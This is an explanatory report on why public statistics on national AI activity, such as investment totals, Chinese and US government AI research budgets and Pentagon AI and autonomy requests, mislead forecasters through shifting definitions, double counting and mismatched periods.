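# Data quality problems in public statistics used to forecast national AI capabilities

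## What national AI statistics are and how forecasts use them

National AI statistics are published figures on a country's AI activity, including government budgets for AI research, investment in AI companies, the number of AI specialists, the number of advanced chips in data centres, and the papers, patents and models its organisations produce. Governments, think tanks and journalists use these figures to compare countries, most often the United States and China. Forecasters use them to estimate where those countries will stand in a few years. Many of the figures have serious faults, which lead to errors in the forecasts. For example, definitions of AI vary between sources, and totals mix promised money with money already spent.

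### Indicators and what they stand for

Statisticians call a figure of this kind an indicator, which the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) defines as a measure, drawn from observed facts, that can reveal relative positions in some area, such as those of countries. In AI, people usually want to know a country's capability, meaning what its organisations can build and run with AI. Nobody can measure this directly, because companies use their best systems internally before releasing them and armed forces keep theirs secret.

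Analysts infer national AI capability from inputs (money, people, chips) and outputs (papers, patents, finished models). Neither tracks capability closely. A billion dollars buys more engineering in one country than in another, and paper counts depend on how much organisations choose to publish. In *Future Indices*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) call this the problem of measurement, in which analysts can measure one thing but want to know another.

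Which country appears to lead in AI can depend on the indicator. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1. But China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, nearly nine times the 34,200 installed in the United States, and the United States ranks only 24th for the share of people who use generative AI. These figures could all be accurate. They measure different things, and none of them measures capability.

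Some organisations combine several indicators into one score, called a composite indicator. The OECD handbook's worked example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines patents per head, royalty income, internet use, high-technology exports, telephones, electricity, schooling and science enrolment. A single score is easier to read than eight tables, but combining indicators does not correct the errors in them. The handbook warns that if the underlying data contain large measurement errors, the conclusions will be open to dispute however good the method.

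### Who produces the numbers

Budget offices publish how much money governments request or allocate, but they have only recently begun to do so for AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, fiscal 2020 was the first year for which the White House released a combined figure for AI research at civilian agencies, $850 million across four agencies.

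Statistics agencies, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, run regular surveys under fixed definitions, but few of their long-running series single out AI. Analysts often use these series to check other data. For example, Lightcast, a company that collects online job adverts, compares its totals with the Bureau's survey of job openings, according to the appendix to Stanford HAI's report.

Commercial databases supply much of the detailed data on AI. The data company Quid tracks investment, Lightcast counts job adverts that ask for AI skills, and LinkedIn counts members who list such skills on their profiles. These firms built their databases for other purposes, and they can change their methods or withdraw access at any time.

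Compilers then gather the figures in one place. Stanford's AI Index takes its investment totals from Quid and its robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, though its staff also measure some things themselves, for instance by searching public contracts for AI terms. Other sites republish the Index's figures. Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026) gives its source as "Quid via AI Index Report", so a number that appears on both sites comes from a single measurement.

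### From event to headline

The $285.9 billion figure for American private investment in AI covers only private financing, such as venture capital, of AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million.

On 31 March 2025, OpenAI announced that it had raised $40 billion. Investors in such deals may pay in instalments or attach conditions, so the money that arrives in a given year can fall short of the announced sum.

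Quid takes its deal records from Capital IQ, a database of companies and deals, and fills gaps from Crunchbase, a similar database. The statistic misses any deal that neither lists. Stanford HAI counts 5,505 private AI funding events worldwide in 2025, of which 324 have no disclosed amount. Those 324 seem to enter the total as zero, because dividing the world total of $344.66 billion by the other 5,181 events gives $66.5 million, the average deal size that Stanford reports.

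Quid classifies companies as AI by searching their descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". A delivery firm that advertises an AI feature can have its whole funding round counted, including money for vans, while a firm that does similar work but describes it in other terms is left out. The period for the $1.5 million funding cut-off is also a little unclear. Stanford HAI's chapter on the economy counts funding since 2013, but its appendix gives the window as January 2015 to December 2025.

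To produce a national total, the compiler needs a country and a year for each deal. Quid can sort companies by headquarters, which is a poor guide to where they spend the money. A few deals dominate the totals, so a mistake about one of them can have a large effect. If Quid counted all of OpenAI's round in 2025, that round makes up 14 per cent of the American total for the year and is more than three times China's total. Assigning a round that large to the wrong year would make the totals for both years wrong.

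The compiler then publishes the total with a label and some caveats. Stanford cautions that Quid's private investment figures leave out government-backed money. Chinese guidance funds, which are state-backed funds that mix government money with capital from other investors, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Anyone who copies only the bar chart loses that caveat. Our World in Data (2026) adds that the data exclude companies' own research, their capital expenditure and all publicly traded firms. Google reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, a good part of it presumably for AI, and none of it is in the $285.9 billion. Comparing the total with CSET's estimate of private AI investment would not reveal the gap, because Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* lists much the same exclusions for that estimate.

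Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the university's own news summary, drops the word "private" from its headline claim that America is "outspending any other country on AI". *Graphs That Explain the State of AI in 2026* (2026), a page on an automatically updated website, also gets the numbers wrong. It gives private investment as $581 billion, with more than $344 billion of it in the United States. However, $581 billion is Stanford's figure for all corporate investment, including mergers and share offerings, and $344 billion is its figure for private investment worldwide. The page therefore overstates American private investment by about $59 billion.

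### Six faults

Nearly everything that goes wrong along the way is one of six faults.

- Wrong boundary: the definition takes in things that are not AI, or shuts out things that are. Quid's keyword search can do both.
- Changed boundary: the definition changes while the statistic keeps its name, which statisticians call definitional drift. Lightcast added 24 skills to its list of AI skills for the 2026 edition of the AI Index. Unless it also recounts earlier years, part of any rise in AI jobs comes from the longer list. The point where old and new figures stop being comparable is a series break.
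- Wrong stage: a figure for money at one stage (announced, legally committed, paid) stands in for another. The backers of Stargate, an American data-centre venture, announced in January 2025 that they planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. To enter $500 billion as American spending in 2025 is to take a plan for a payment.
- Counted twice: the same money, person or asset enters a total more than once. Suppose investors give a start-up $2 billion and it uses the money to buy another AI company. A total that adds funding rounds to acquisitions, as Stanford's corporate figure does, can show $4 billion.
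- Left out: the source cannot reach part of the activity. The share it does reach is its coverage. LinkedIn's country sample for the AI Index includes Hong Kong and has no mainland China. In the United States, 49 federal agencies did not report to USAspending, the government's public spending database, according to an audit that Stanford HAI cites.
- Unlike units: a comparison sets different kinds of quantity side by side, such as dollars from different years or a yearly amount against a total for a decade.

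That last mistake often comes from confusing a stock with a flow. A stock is a total built up over many years, and a flow is the amount for one period. For example, factories around the world installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, which is a flow, and had 4,664,000 in operation, which is a stock. The stock grew by 382,000 from 4,282,000 a year earlier, so about 160,000 old robots must have gone out of service.

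The difference between a multi-year total and a one-year figure is easier to miss with money. Stanford HAI compares the $20.4 billion that the US government put into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024 with the $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone, a ratio of 14 to 1. Private investment from 2013 to 2024 was about $471 billion (the AI Index's total since 2013, minus 2025), so the ratio over matching periods is 23 to 1, and the mismatched comparison understates the gap. For China, a mismatched comparison exaggerates the gap. The $184 billion from guidance funds is nearly 15 times the $12.4 billion of private investment in one year, but only about 1.4 times China's private total of $131.8 billion since 2013, and even those periods do not quite match.

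### Bias and random error

An error can be a bias, which pushes a figure in the same direction every time, or random, which raises it sometimes and lowers it at other times. Deals without a disclosed price always lower an investment total, so they cause bias. Typing errors in the amounts are mostly random. Averaging over many deals or several years reduces random error because the highs and lows cancel, but it doesn't reduce bias.

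A steady bias is often tolerable. If a source misses a fifth of all deals every year, its count is a fifth too low but its growth rate is right, and if it misses the same fifth in every country, its ranking of countries is right too. Bias is a bigger problem when it differs between countries or changes over time. For example, a source that excludes government funding probably misses a larger share of China's total than of Britain's, and more years of the same data will not correct that.

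### Four uses in forecasting

Forecasters use national AI statistics in four ways. They extend trends, assuming that past patterns will hold. They use the statistics as inputs to models, for example to predict how strong a country's AI systems will be from its investment or chip counts. They use them to settle forecasting questions, in which people give probabilities for a future value and their forecasts are later checked against the published figure. They also use them to rank countries, but a ranking is of little use unless the order holds under reasonable changes of definition, source and year.

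Foretell, a crowd-forecasting project that CSET launched in June 2020, shows how much a forecast can depend on one data source. According to CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020), the project aimed to connect near-term data with the large questions that matter to policymakers. Its staff wrote three scenarios for 2025, in which tension between the United States and China rose or fell and the American AI industry boomed or declined. Nobody can observe a scenario directly, so they broke each one into predictors, such as rising Pentagon investment in AI research, and chose published metrics for each predictor. For Pentagon investment, these were AI research contracts and AI grants.

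Software then projected each metric forward from its past values, and a crowd of about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, could forecast the same metric. Page and colleagues defined the trend departure as the difference between the crowd's forecast and the projection, divided by the width of the projection's confidence interval, the range in which they would expect the value to fall if the old pattern held. For trade between the United States and China in 2021, the crowd's forecast was $142 billion below the projection and the interval was $156 billion wide, which gives 0.9. The trend departure was 0.4 for Pentagon AI contracts and 0 for grants, an average of 0.2 in the direction of more investment. The CSET team judged the two scenarios with rising tension and rising Pentagon investment the most likely, partly because of these results.

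A flaw in the data can affect this method at three points. The projection is based on past values, the forecasters look at those values before they answer, and a later value from the same source determines how the question is resolved.

The grants metric was vulnerable to back-filling, in which the data supplier adds records to past periods. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2020), a question page in the archive of Foretell's successor, counts a grant as AI if its abstract mentions "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", and takes the amounts from Dimensions, a database of research grants. In June 2020 that database showed only $7.1 million for the year to late May. The crowd's mean forecast for the second half of the year was $94.6 million and the answer was $41.3 million. The crowd may have overestimated the Pentagon's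 grants, or Dimensions may not yet have held all of them, and the published result doesn't show which. The page for the next round, *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021), gives the earlier period as July to September, although the original question ran to December. An administrator later voided this round because back-filled data had undermined it.

The contracts question, *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020), went better. It relied on Bloomberg Government's category for AI contracts, and the answer fell between $400 million and $500 million, the range the crowd had thought most likely, at 35 per cent. But the project then lost access to Bloomberg Government's data, and an administrator also voided the follow-up, *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2021). Official budget documents could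 not simply replace the database, because the Pentagon's budget request separates research from procurement but not grants from contracts, while federal contract records separate grants from contracts but not research from procurement.

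## What counts as AI in a government budget

Most government budgets have no line for AI. Finance ministries sort money by department, programme and stage of research, and AI work appears in all of these categories. A health agency may pay for software that reads scans while a transport ministry pays for driverless buses. To get a figure for AI, someone has to go through the programmes and decide which ones count as AI.

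Analysts identify AI spending in two main ways. In keyword classification, they search the descriptions of grants or projects for terms such as "machine learning" and count whatever matches. In category classification, they assign each project to one subject on a fixed list, according to its main purpose. A project to build a warehouse robot that recognises parcels would count as AI under the first method if its description mentions computer vision, but would probably count as robotics under the second. Both methods are reasonable, but one can give a total several times larger than the other for the same government in the same year.

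### CSET's estimate of China's spending in 2018

*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET paper by Acharya and Arnold (2019), estimates how much the Chinese government spent on AI research and development in 2018. China's finance ministry reports that the government spent 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) on science and technology that year, including 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) on basic research, applied research and experimental development, the three activities that usually make up R&D. The ministry gives no figure for AI within any of them. Acharya and Arnold therefore picked well-documented funding programmes to stand in for each kind of research, worked out what share of those programmes' funding went to AI, and multiplied the ministry's totals by that share.

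For basic research, Acharya and Arnold used the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. They searched the titles and abstracts of its 2018 grants for 20 terms, including "deep learning" and "computer vision", and found 1,268 matching grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 per cent of the money. In the foundation's own accounts for its main grant programme, AI received 1.2 per cent, or 3.2 per cent with automation included. They settled on a range of 1 to 3 per cent for AI's share.

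Applied research and experimental development affect the result much more, because together they receive nearly six times as much money. Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programs as a stand-in for this spending. Through these programs, the central government invites proposals for specified sub-projects. They collected 40 calls for proposals issued between October 2018 and August 2019, which described 594 sub-projects, and then applied two keyword rules.

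- The generous rule counted a sub-project if its description, or that of the programme it belonged to, used a word such as "AI", "intelligent", "smart", "robot" or "autonomous". 85 sub-projects qualified, or 14.3 per cent.
- The strict rule looked only at the sub-project's own description, which had to mention AI or data mining, or combine a word such as "intelligent" or "smart" with "system" or "control". 22 qualified, or 3.7 per cent.

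The strict rule is loose enough to count a "smart irrigation system" as AI, and it can also miss real AI work. The list included technical terms such as "neural network" and "reinforcement learning", but none matched anything because the short descriptions give the goal but not the technique. A sub-project that used a neural network to find faults in turbines would count only if the official who wrote the call described it as intelligent.

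The calls give no budget for individual sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that each programme split its money equally among them. On that assumption, AI projects received 3 per cent of the money under the strict rule and 13 per cent under the generous one. They cut the upper figure to 10 per cent, partly because many of the extra projects involved robots and "smart" infrastructure, where much of the money probably goes on hardware. This adjustment is sensible but is a judgement, and it lowered the upper estimate by about $1.6 billion.

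Estimating military spending on AI required more guesswork. The finance ministry's total includes 308.8 billion yuan that it doesn't assign to any line, and earlier scholars had inferred that much of such unassigned money was military. Acharya and Arnold assumed that about 60 per cent of it paid for R&D and that the armed forces devoted a similar share of their research to AI as civilian agencies did.

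| Kind of research | Total, 2018 | Assumed AI share | AI spending | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion | Low to moderate |
| Applied and experimental | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion | Low |
| Defence | Up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion | Very low |
| All | | | $2.0–8.4 billion | Very low |

The totals in the second column are single numbers, so the width of the final range comes entirely from the AI share. Well over half of that width comes from applied and experimental research, where the two keyword rules set the limits. The true figure could be below the range, because the defence row assumes at both ends that all the unassigned money was military, which Acharya and Arnold themselves consider highly unlikely.

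The researchers asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude of their estimate, which was a few billion dollars and at most about $10 billion. Even this rough estimate was enough to reject the claim, often backed by a $70 billion forecast, that China spent tens of billions a year on AI research. To reach even $20 billion, AI would have had to account for nearly a third of all the public R&D spending China reported, and the researchers found nothing close to that share in the programmes they examined.

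### The Institute for Defense Analyses and its four conditions

Two months later, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) published a much smaller figure in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, identifying $138 million of Chinese spending on AI research in 2018. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and wanted to know which Chinese expenditures could fairly be compared with the US government's figure for non-defence AI research. They counted only expenditures that met four conditions.

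- The central government makes it. The American figure covers only federal money, so spending by Chinese provinces and cities doesn't count, and the team treated state-owned companies as businesses.
- It is mainly for AI, under the definition that the US government uses for its own budget.
- It is mainly for R&D. Money that a company can spend on marketing, or on refining a product it already sells, fails this test.
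- It is viable, meaning that the government is likely to provide the money. The team graded each expenditure as actual, estimated, budgeted or aspirational.

The team applied these conditions to four Chinese funding channels. The National Natural Science Foundation met all of them. The National Key R&D Programs met the first only in part, because local governments sponsor some projects and the published guides often don't list the funder. The AI "Megaproject", part of a set of large national research efforts, met the fourth only in part, because the government had published a budget for it but no record of what each recipient got. Guidance funds failed at least three conditions, and the team left them out of the total.

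The second condition reduced the number the most. The US government divides computing research into categories (11 at the time) and places each project in the one that fits its main purpose. The AI category includes machine learning, computer vision, language processing and similar work, but only where no other category fits better. Colvin and colleagues wrote working rules for all 11 categories and sorted the Chinese projects by hand.

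One research team had award data for 62 of China's National Key R&D Programs, covering 1,216 projects worth 21.98 billion yuan ($3.3 billion). A keyword search found 61 projects with some possible link to AI. After reading the descriptions, the team classified only 11 of them as AI, worth $24 million. Another 33 belonged in neighbouring areas such as data management, networks and robotics, and 17 fitted none of the team's categories. Many of the descriptions contained the words "artificial intelligence" but had little or nothing to do with it. Counting every keyword match as AI would have misclassified about four in five of the 61 projects by the team's standard.

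For the foundation, they counted funding under five subject codes that clearly covered AI, such as machine learning and natural language processing, which gave $32 million. The Megaproject had 16 research tasks and a budget of 870 million yuan. Ten of the tasks qualified as AI, so they counted ten sixteenths of the budget, or $82 million, assuming that every task received the same amount.

Colvin and colleagues call the $138 million total a lower bound because it leaves out any AI work inside projects they classified under other subjects. But it may be too high as a figure for 2018 alone. The Megaproject accounts for 59 per cent of the total, and the team assumed that its budget covered the whole life of projects that typically run for three to five years.

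The analysts declined to estimate a national total. Only the foundation and the National Key R&D Programs publish enough data for their whole portfolios to be examined, and together they spend about 10 per cent of China's non-defence R&D money. Both award it by open competition, which makes them among the country's most transparent channels, so the other 90 per cent is likely to be harder to examine. The two are also a poor sample. The analysts chose them because they were known to fund AI, and the AI share elsewhere could well be lower.

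### Why the two totals differ

Acharya and Arnold's CSET range is 15 to 60 times the Institute for Defense Analyses figure of $138 million, but the two measure different things. The CSET range estimates everything the Chinese state spent on AI research, including spending by local governments and the armed forces. The $138 million counts only what one team could find and classify in three channels of central government funding.

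Colvin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by working out what CSET's shares imply for the same three channels. For the foundation, they used CSET's figures for its main grant programme only.

| Channel | Institute for Defense Analyses | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation | $32 million (1.0%) | $18–54 million (1.1–3.2%) |
| National Key R&D Programs | $24 million (0.7%) | $62–267 million (3.0–13%) |
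| AI Megaproject | $82 million | $131 million |
| Total | $138 million | $211–452 million |

The percentages are shares of the money that each team examined. On this basis the CSET total is only 1.5 to 3.3 times as large.

The remaining gap comes mostly from differences in what each team counted as AI, and it is widest for the National Key R&D Programs. If Colvin and colleagues had also counted the 33 projects in neighbouring categories, their AI share there would have been 3.5 per cent instead of 0.7, close to CSET's strict figure of 3 per cent. Definitions also affected the totals for the foundation's grants. CSET found $118 million using a keyword search, while Colvin and colleagues found $32 million using subject codes, although both covered most of the foundation's spending in the same year.

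The rest of the difference comes from extrapolation. Acharya and Arnold applied their shares to the whole national R&D budget, which Colvin and colleagues refused to do. If Colvin and colleagues had extrapolated from their own shares, their civilian total would have been about $470 million, compared with at least $1.7 billion in the CSET paper. Definitions alone can therefore change the low end of the civilian estimate by a factor of more than three, even when both estimates are extrapolated.

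The CSET range, though uncertain, is the better estimate of roughly how much China's government put into AI research in 2018, because the $138 million figure was never meant to cover the whole country. The $138 million is useful for checking whether a particular Chinese programme resembles American spending. The US government planned $654.4 million for its AI category in fiscal 2020, nearly five times as much, but this ratio does not show how much more America spends than China, because the American figure covers the civilian government and the Chinese one covers only a small part of China's.

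Grants from the US National Science Foundation and its Chinese counterpart are the closest match between the two countries' AI funding, but a dollar of each covers different costs, even when both go to the same kind of machine-learning project. The US grants can pay up to two months of a lead researcher's salary, whereas the Chinese grants can't pay any.

### Core and crosscut AI in the US budget

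The American definition comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates federal research on computing. After an executive order required agencies to account for AI spending in a standard way, NITRD began to report two amounts. "Core AI" covers research whose main purpose is AI. "AI crosscut" covers AI work inside projects that have a different main purpose and that agencies file under other categories.

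The line between core AI and related research can be quite fine. Research on general methods for machine vision is core AI, but a robot that uses machine vision belongs under robotics. A chip optimised for neural networks is core AI, while general research on brain-inspired computing goes under high-capability computing. Research on security flaws specific to AI systems is core AI, but other cybersecurity research is not.

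The fiscal 2020 budget request included $654.4 million for core AI and $319.1 million for the crosscut, a total of $973.5 million. The White House had first announced $850 million, which covered only four agencies. None of these figures includes defence. Acharya and Arnold cite a Bloomberg Government count that put the Pentagon's planned AI research at $4 billion, which would raise the total to nearly $5 billion. An article could therefore use at least four figures from the same budget request, ranging from $0.65 billion to about $5 billion, for "US government spending on AI research".

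The latest official figures are in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May 2026.

| Fiscal year | Core AI | AI crosscut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (actual) | $2,237.0 million | $1,674.3 million | $3,911.3 million |
| 2025 (estimated) | $2,357.4 million | $1,833.9 million | $4,191.3 million |
| 2026 (requested) | $1,834.0 million | $988.8 million | $2,822.8 million |

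These totals include the Pentagon's research, and NITRD has revised its categories over the years, so the rise since 2020 is not a reliable measure of growth. Without the Pentagon's research, the 2024 total would be about $3.1 billion.

The choice of boundary can affect the size of the total, the apparent trend and which agency appears to lead. Between 2025 and 2026, core AI falls by 22 per cent and the crosscut by 46 per cent. Part of both falls may never happen, since NITRD notes that agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority areas. In 2024 the National Science Foundation spent $550 million on core AI, nearly twice as much as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, which spent $290 million. Once the crosscut is included, NIH comes first with $1.27 billion and the National Science Foundation second with $825 million.

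The crosscut is also the weaker of the two measurements, because agencies have to estimate what fraction of a project is AI. NIH attributes 40.3 per cent of its spending on large-scale data management to AI in 2024, 2025 and 2026, although it plans to cut that spending by more than a third in 2026. The AI shares of its human-computer interaction, education and software categories are also constant. NIH seems to apply a fixed percentage to each category instead of counting the AI work each year. If so, its crosscut figure can't show whether medical research is shifting towards AI, and NIH supplies more than half of the whole government's crosscut in each of the three years.

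### The AI Index's count of federal grants

Stanford HAI's AI Index measures American spending by awards instead of budgets. It counts $5.05 billion of AI grants in 2024, plus $0.69 billion of contracts and $0.12 billion of "other transaction agreements", which are flexible deals outside normal procurement rules. The grants alone are 29 per cent more than NITRD's total for that year, even though that total also includes contracts and work in the government's own laboratories.

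The Index relies on keywords, with more checking than CSET did. According to the report's appendix, Stanford HAI built a dictionary of AI terms, used software to add words that appear in similar contexts, and reviewed the additions by hand. It then searched the text of every award, and language models scored how closely each match related to AI topics. Staff read all the high-value awards and any that scored below 20 per cent, and the rest counted as AI automatically. That threshold is lenient, so the Index probably includes some awards with only a modest AI component.

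Most of the excess over the official figure seems to come from one agency. The Index attributes 37.6 per cent of the 2024 grants, about $1.9 billion, to the National Science Foundation. NITRD gives $825 million for the same agency, including the crosscut. The difference, nearly $1.1 billion, is almost as large as the gap between the Index's grant total and NITRD's overall total. The foundation reported spending $2.0 billion on all computing research, of which AI is one part.

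There are several likely reasons for this.

- NITRD covers research on computing, and the Index covers grants of any kind. A chemistry grant that uses machine learning to screen molecules will match the Index's dictionary, but the foundation may not report it to NITRD at all.
- The Index counts an award in full from the first point at which AI appears in its records. In the crosscut, agencies report only the part that they consider AI.
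- The Index counts obligations, meaning money that an agency has legally committed, and NITRD's figures for 2024 are budget authority, meaning the money that Congress allowed agencies to commit. An agency can commit several years of a grant at once, so the two can differ in any one year.
- Agencies sometimes cancel part of an earlier commitment. The Index ignores cancellations in the first year after AI appears in an award, which raises its total slightly.

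The published methods don't allow anyone to divide the $1.1 billion among these causes. An analyst would need to match the list of projects that the foundation reports to NITRD against the grants that the Index counts. The first two causes probably explain more than the accounting ones, because they are differences of definition and apply to every award.

The two sources give similar figures for the Pentagon in 2024. The Index's shares imply about $0.7 billion, and NITRD reports $0.8 billion. The match is partly luck, because the Index includes purchases of finished AI products, which NITRD leaves out, but misses research that the Pentagon does in its own laboratories.

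Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) counts 1,743 new federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026), the Pentagon accounts for 1,319 of them, with a potential value of $90.7 billion. That figure is the most the Pentagon could spend under those contracts, and it can include the full value of a broad computer services contract whose description mentions AI only once.

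## When the definition changes from one year to the next

Definitional drift occurs when an organisation changes what it counts as AI from one year to the next. The resulting break in the series can easily be mistaken for growth. Suppose a ministry reports $100 million of AI research in one year and $150 million in the next, but started counting robotics as AI in between. If robotics makes up $45 million of the new total, AI research under the old definition grew by 5 per cent, while the published figures suggest 50 per cent.

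A series break is different from two organisations disagreeing about the same year. For fiscal 2025 the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI. Deltek, a company that analyses government markets for contractors, counted $20.9 billion by searching the same request for keywords, as it explains in *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget*. The Pentagon's figure was in line with its 2024 plan, and Deltek's was only $25 million higher than the year before, so neither series suggests much growth. But a forecaster who takes one year from each could mistake the difference between the two counts for a change in spending.

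### The Pentagon's $13.4 billion

When DefenseScoop (2024), a defence technology news site, asked which programmes the $1.8 billion request for 2025 covered, officials could not immediately list them. The Pentagon's chief budget official, Mike McCord, told reporters that AI was part of "so many things" that a detailed breakdown was tricky, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon trims tech research funding request; AI, networking flat*. A separate $1.4 billion went to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to link sensors and weapons across the armed forces.

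A year later, officials emphasized a different category. In DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*, a senior defence official describes a fiscal 2026 request of $13.4 billion "for autonomy and autonomous systems" and says this was the first year autonomy had its own section. The official also gave a breakdown of the money.

| Part of the 2026 request | Amount |
|---|---|
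| Uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft | $9.4 billion |
| Vessels on the water | $1.7 billion |
| Autonomy software and other shared technology | $1.2 billion |
| Underwater systems | $734 million |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million |

These parts come to about $13.2 billion, and aircraft account for 70 per cent of the $13.4 billion headline figure. A remotely operated aircraft has a pilot at a control station and may use very little AI. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) labels the headline figure more carefully, as money for "autonomous and remotely operated systems".

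Much of the coverage lost that distinction. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described a budget line for "autonomy and AI systems". CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) named AI before autonomy, and in March 2026 *Pentagon's $13.4B AI Budget Sets Defense Spending Record* (Almeida, 2026) left autonomy out of the headline. A reader who compared that headline with the $1.8 billion for 2025 would conclude that the Pentagon's AI budget had grown more than sevenfold in a year.

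Spending had not risen sevenfold, because much of the money was already in the budget under other names. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, traced it by searching for terms such as "autonomous" and "remotely operated". The best evidence on growth is from a Navy official at the same briefing, who put the Navy's share at $5.3 billion, $2.2 billion more than in 2025. That is a large increase, of about 70 per cent. It also means the Navy must have had about $3.1 billion for such systems in 2025, more than the whole department's AI request for that year, so the old AI figure cannot have covered the same spending as the new autonomy figure.

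The amount requested for AI itself in 2026 is harder to find. The overview's paragraph on AI has no dollar total, although the next paragraph gives $2.9 billion for microelectronics. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* (2025) lists basic AI research alongside undersea drones, drone swarms and uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighter jets. Within the $13.4 billion, the closest match is the $1.2 billion for software and shared technology, but this leaves out any AI for other purposes, such as intelligence analysis.

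The $200 million that MeriTalk also reports "specifically for AI and automation technology" is probably not the AI part of the total, though Almeida repeats it as if it were. MeriTalk mentions it together with $150 million for replacing old business systems, and links both to the department's effort to pass its financial audit.

HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* lists $20.3 million in 2025 funding for the Army research programme of that name and a lower request of $13.7 million for 2026. The programme is too small to show that AI spending fell overall, but it shows that the headline does not reveal what happened to a particular AI programme.

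### The 2027 request

The department, which now also uses the name Department of War, changed its categories again for fiscal 2027. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) requests $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control together, which the 2025 request had listed separately. Later, the book calls the full $58.5 billion an investment "in AI". The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also describes the whole sum as AI-related.

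The reported figure rises 32-fold, from $1.8 billion for 2025 to $58.5 billion for 2027. A fairer comparison adds the command-and-control money to the 2025 figure, bringing it to $3.2 billion. It also removes $46 billion from the 2027 figure for a new multi-year fund for government-owned supercomputers and data centres, which the department calls the AI Arsenal. The remaining $12.5 billion is about four times the adjusted 2025 figure. Some of that rise may still come from a wider definition, since $6.8 billion of the 2027 money pays for putting AI into "platforms, systems, and workflows", and nobody has a programme list for 2025 to check it against. But fourfold is a much better estimate than 32-fold, and it suggests that spending plans did grow quickly.

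Autonomy has a similar problem. Three amounts in the 2027 request are almost the same size and easy to confuse.

| Label | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | $39.2 billion for autonomous systems and $14.4 billion for defence against drones |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | The same $39.2 billion, plus $14.8 billion for other systems |
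| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | One office's budget: $53.6 billion that depends on a separate bill, plus $1 billion in the regular budget |

Only the $54 billion category continues the $13.4 billion series from 2026. Without the Drone Dominance money, that category comes to $14.8 billion, about 10 per cent more than in 2026. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the 2026 figure also includes money from a separate bill, according to the slides for that year's request, the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025).

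The labels also vary between the department's own documents. Slides in the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) list $20.6 billion for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems", including uncrewed fighter and refuelling aircraft. The overview book lists the same $20.6 billion as the total for defence against drones. An analyst using the slides could add the $20.6 billion to Drone Dominance and get $74.2 billion for autonomy, instead of $54 billion.

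The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and tests drones and the software that coordinates them, had $225.9 million in 2026. Its $54.6 billion request is about 240 times as large. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

This growth rate is misleading for three reasons. The office took over the work of Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, so its job has changed somewhat. The Drone Dominance money covers several years but all appears in the 2027 request. Finally, 98 per cent of the request depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, according to officials in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).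 The regular budget contains only $1 billion for the office, 4.4 times its 2026 funding.

Congress had not provided the rest by August 2026. According to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026), none of the congressional spending bills included the reconciliation money. The House Appropriations Committee's bill gave the office $1 billion, matching the regular request. The administration had also built its 2026 request around a reconciliation bill, which Congress passed. But the official in charge of the Pentagon's budget said the department had used reconciliation money partly for one-time increases, so 2027 would be a poor starting point for a trend even if the 2027 bill passes.

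### Civilian research figures

The official figures for civilian AI research have changed less visibly. A 2020 law required NITRD to include the National AI Research Institutes, a group of research centres led by the National Science Foundation, and they first appeared in the fiscal 2022 report. A series that starts in 2020 therefore has a break in 2022, though probably a small one. In 2023 the institutes received $118.5 million of the $3.12 billion total for AI research. Including them can't have added more than about 4 per cent to that year's total, and it added less if agencies already counted some of the money as core AI.

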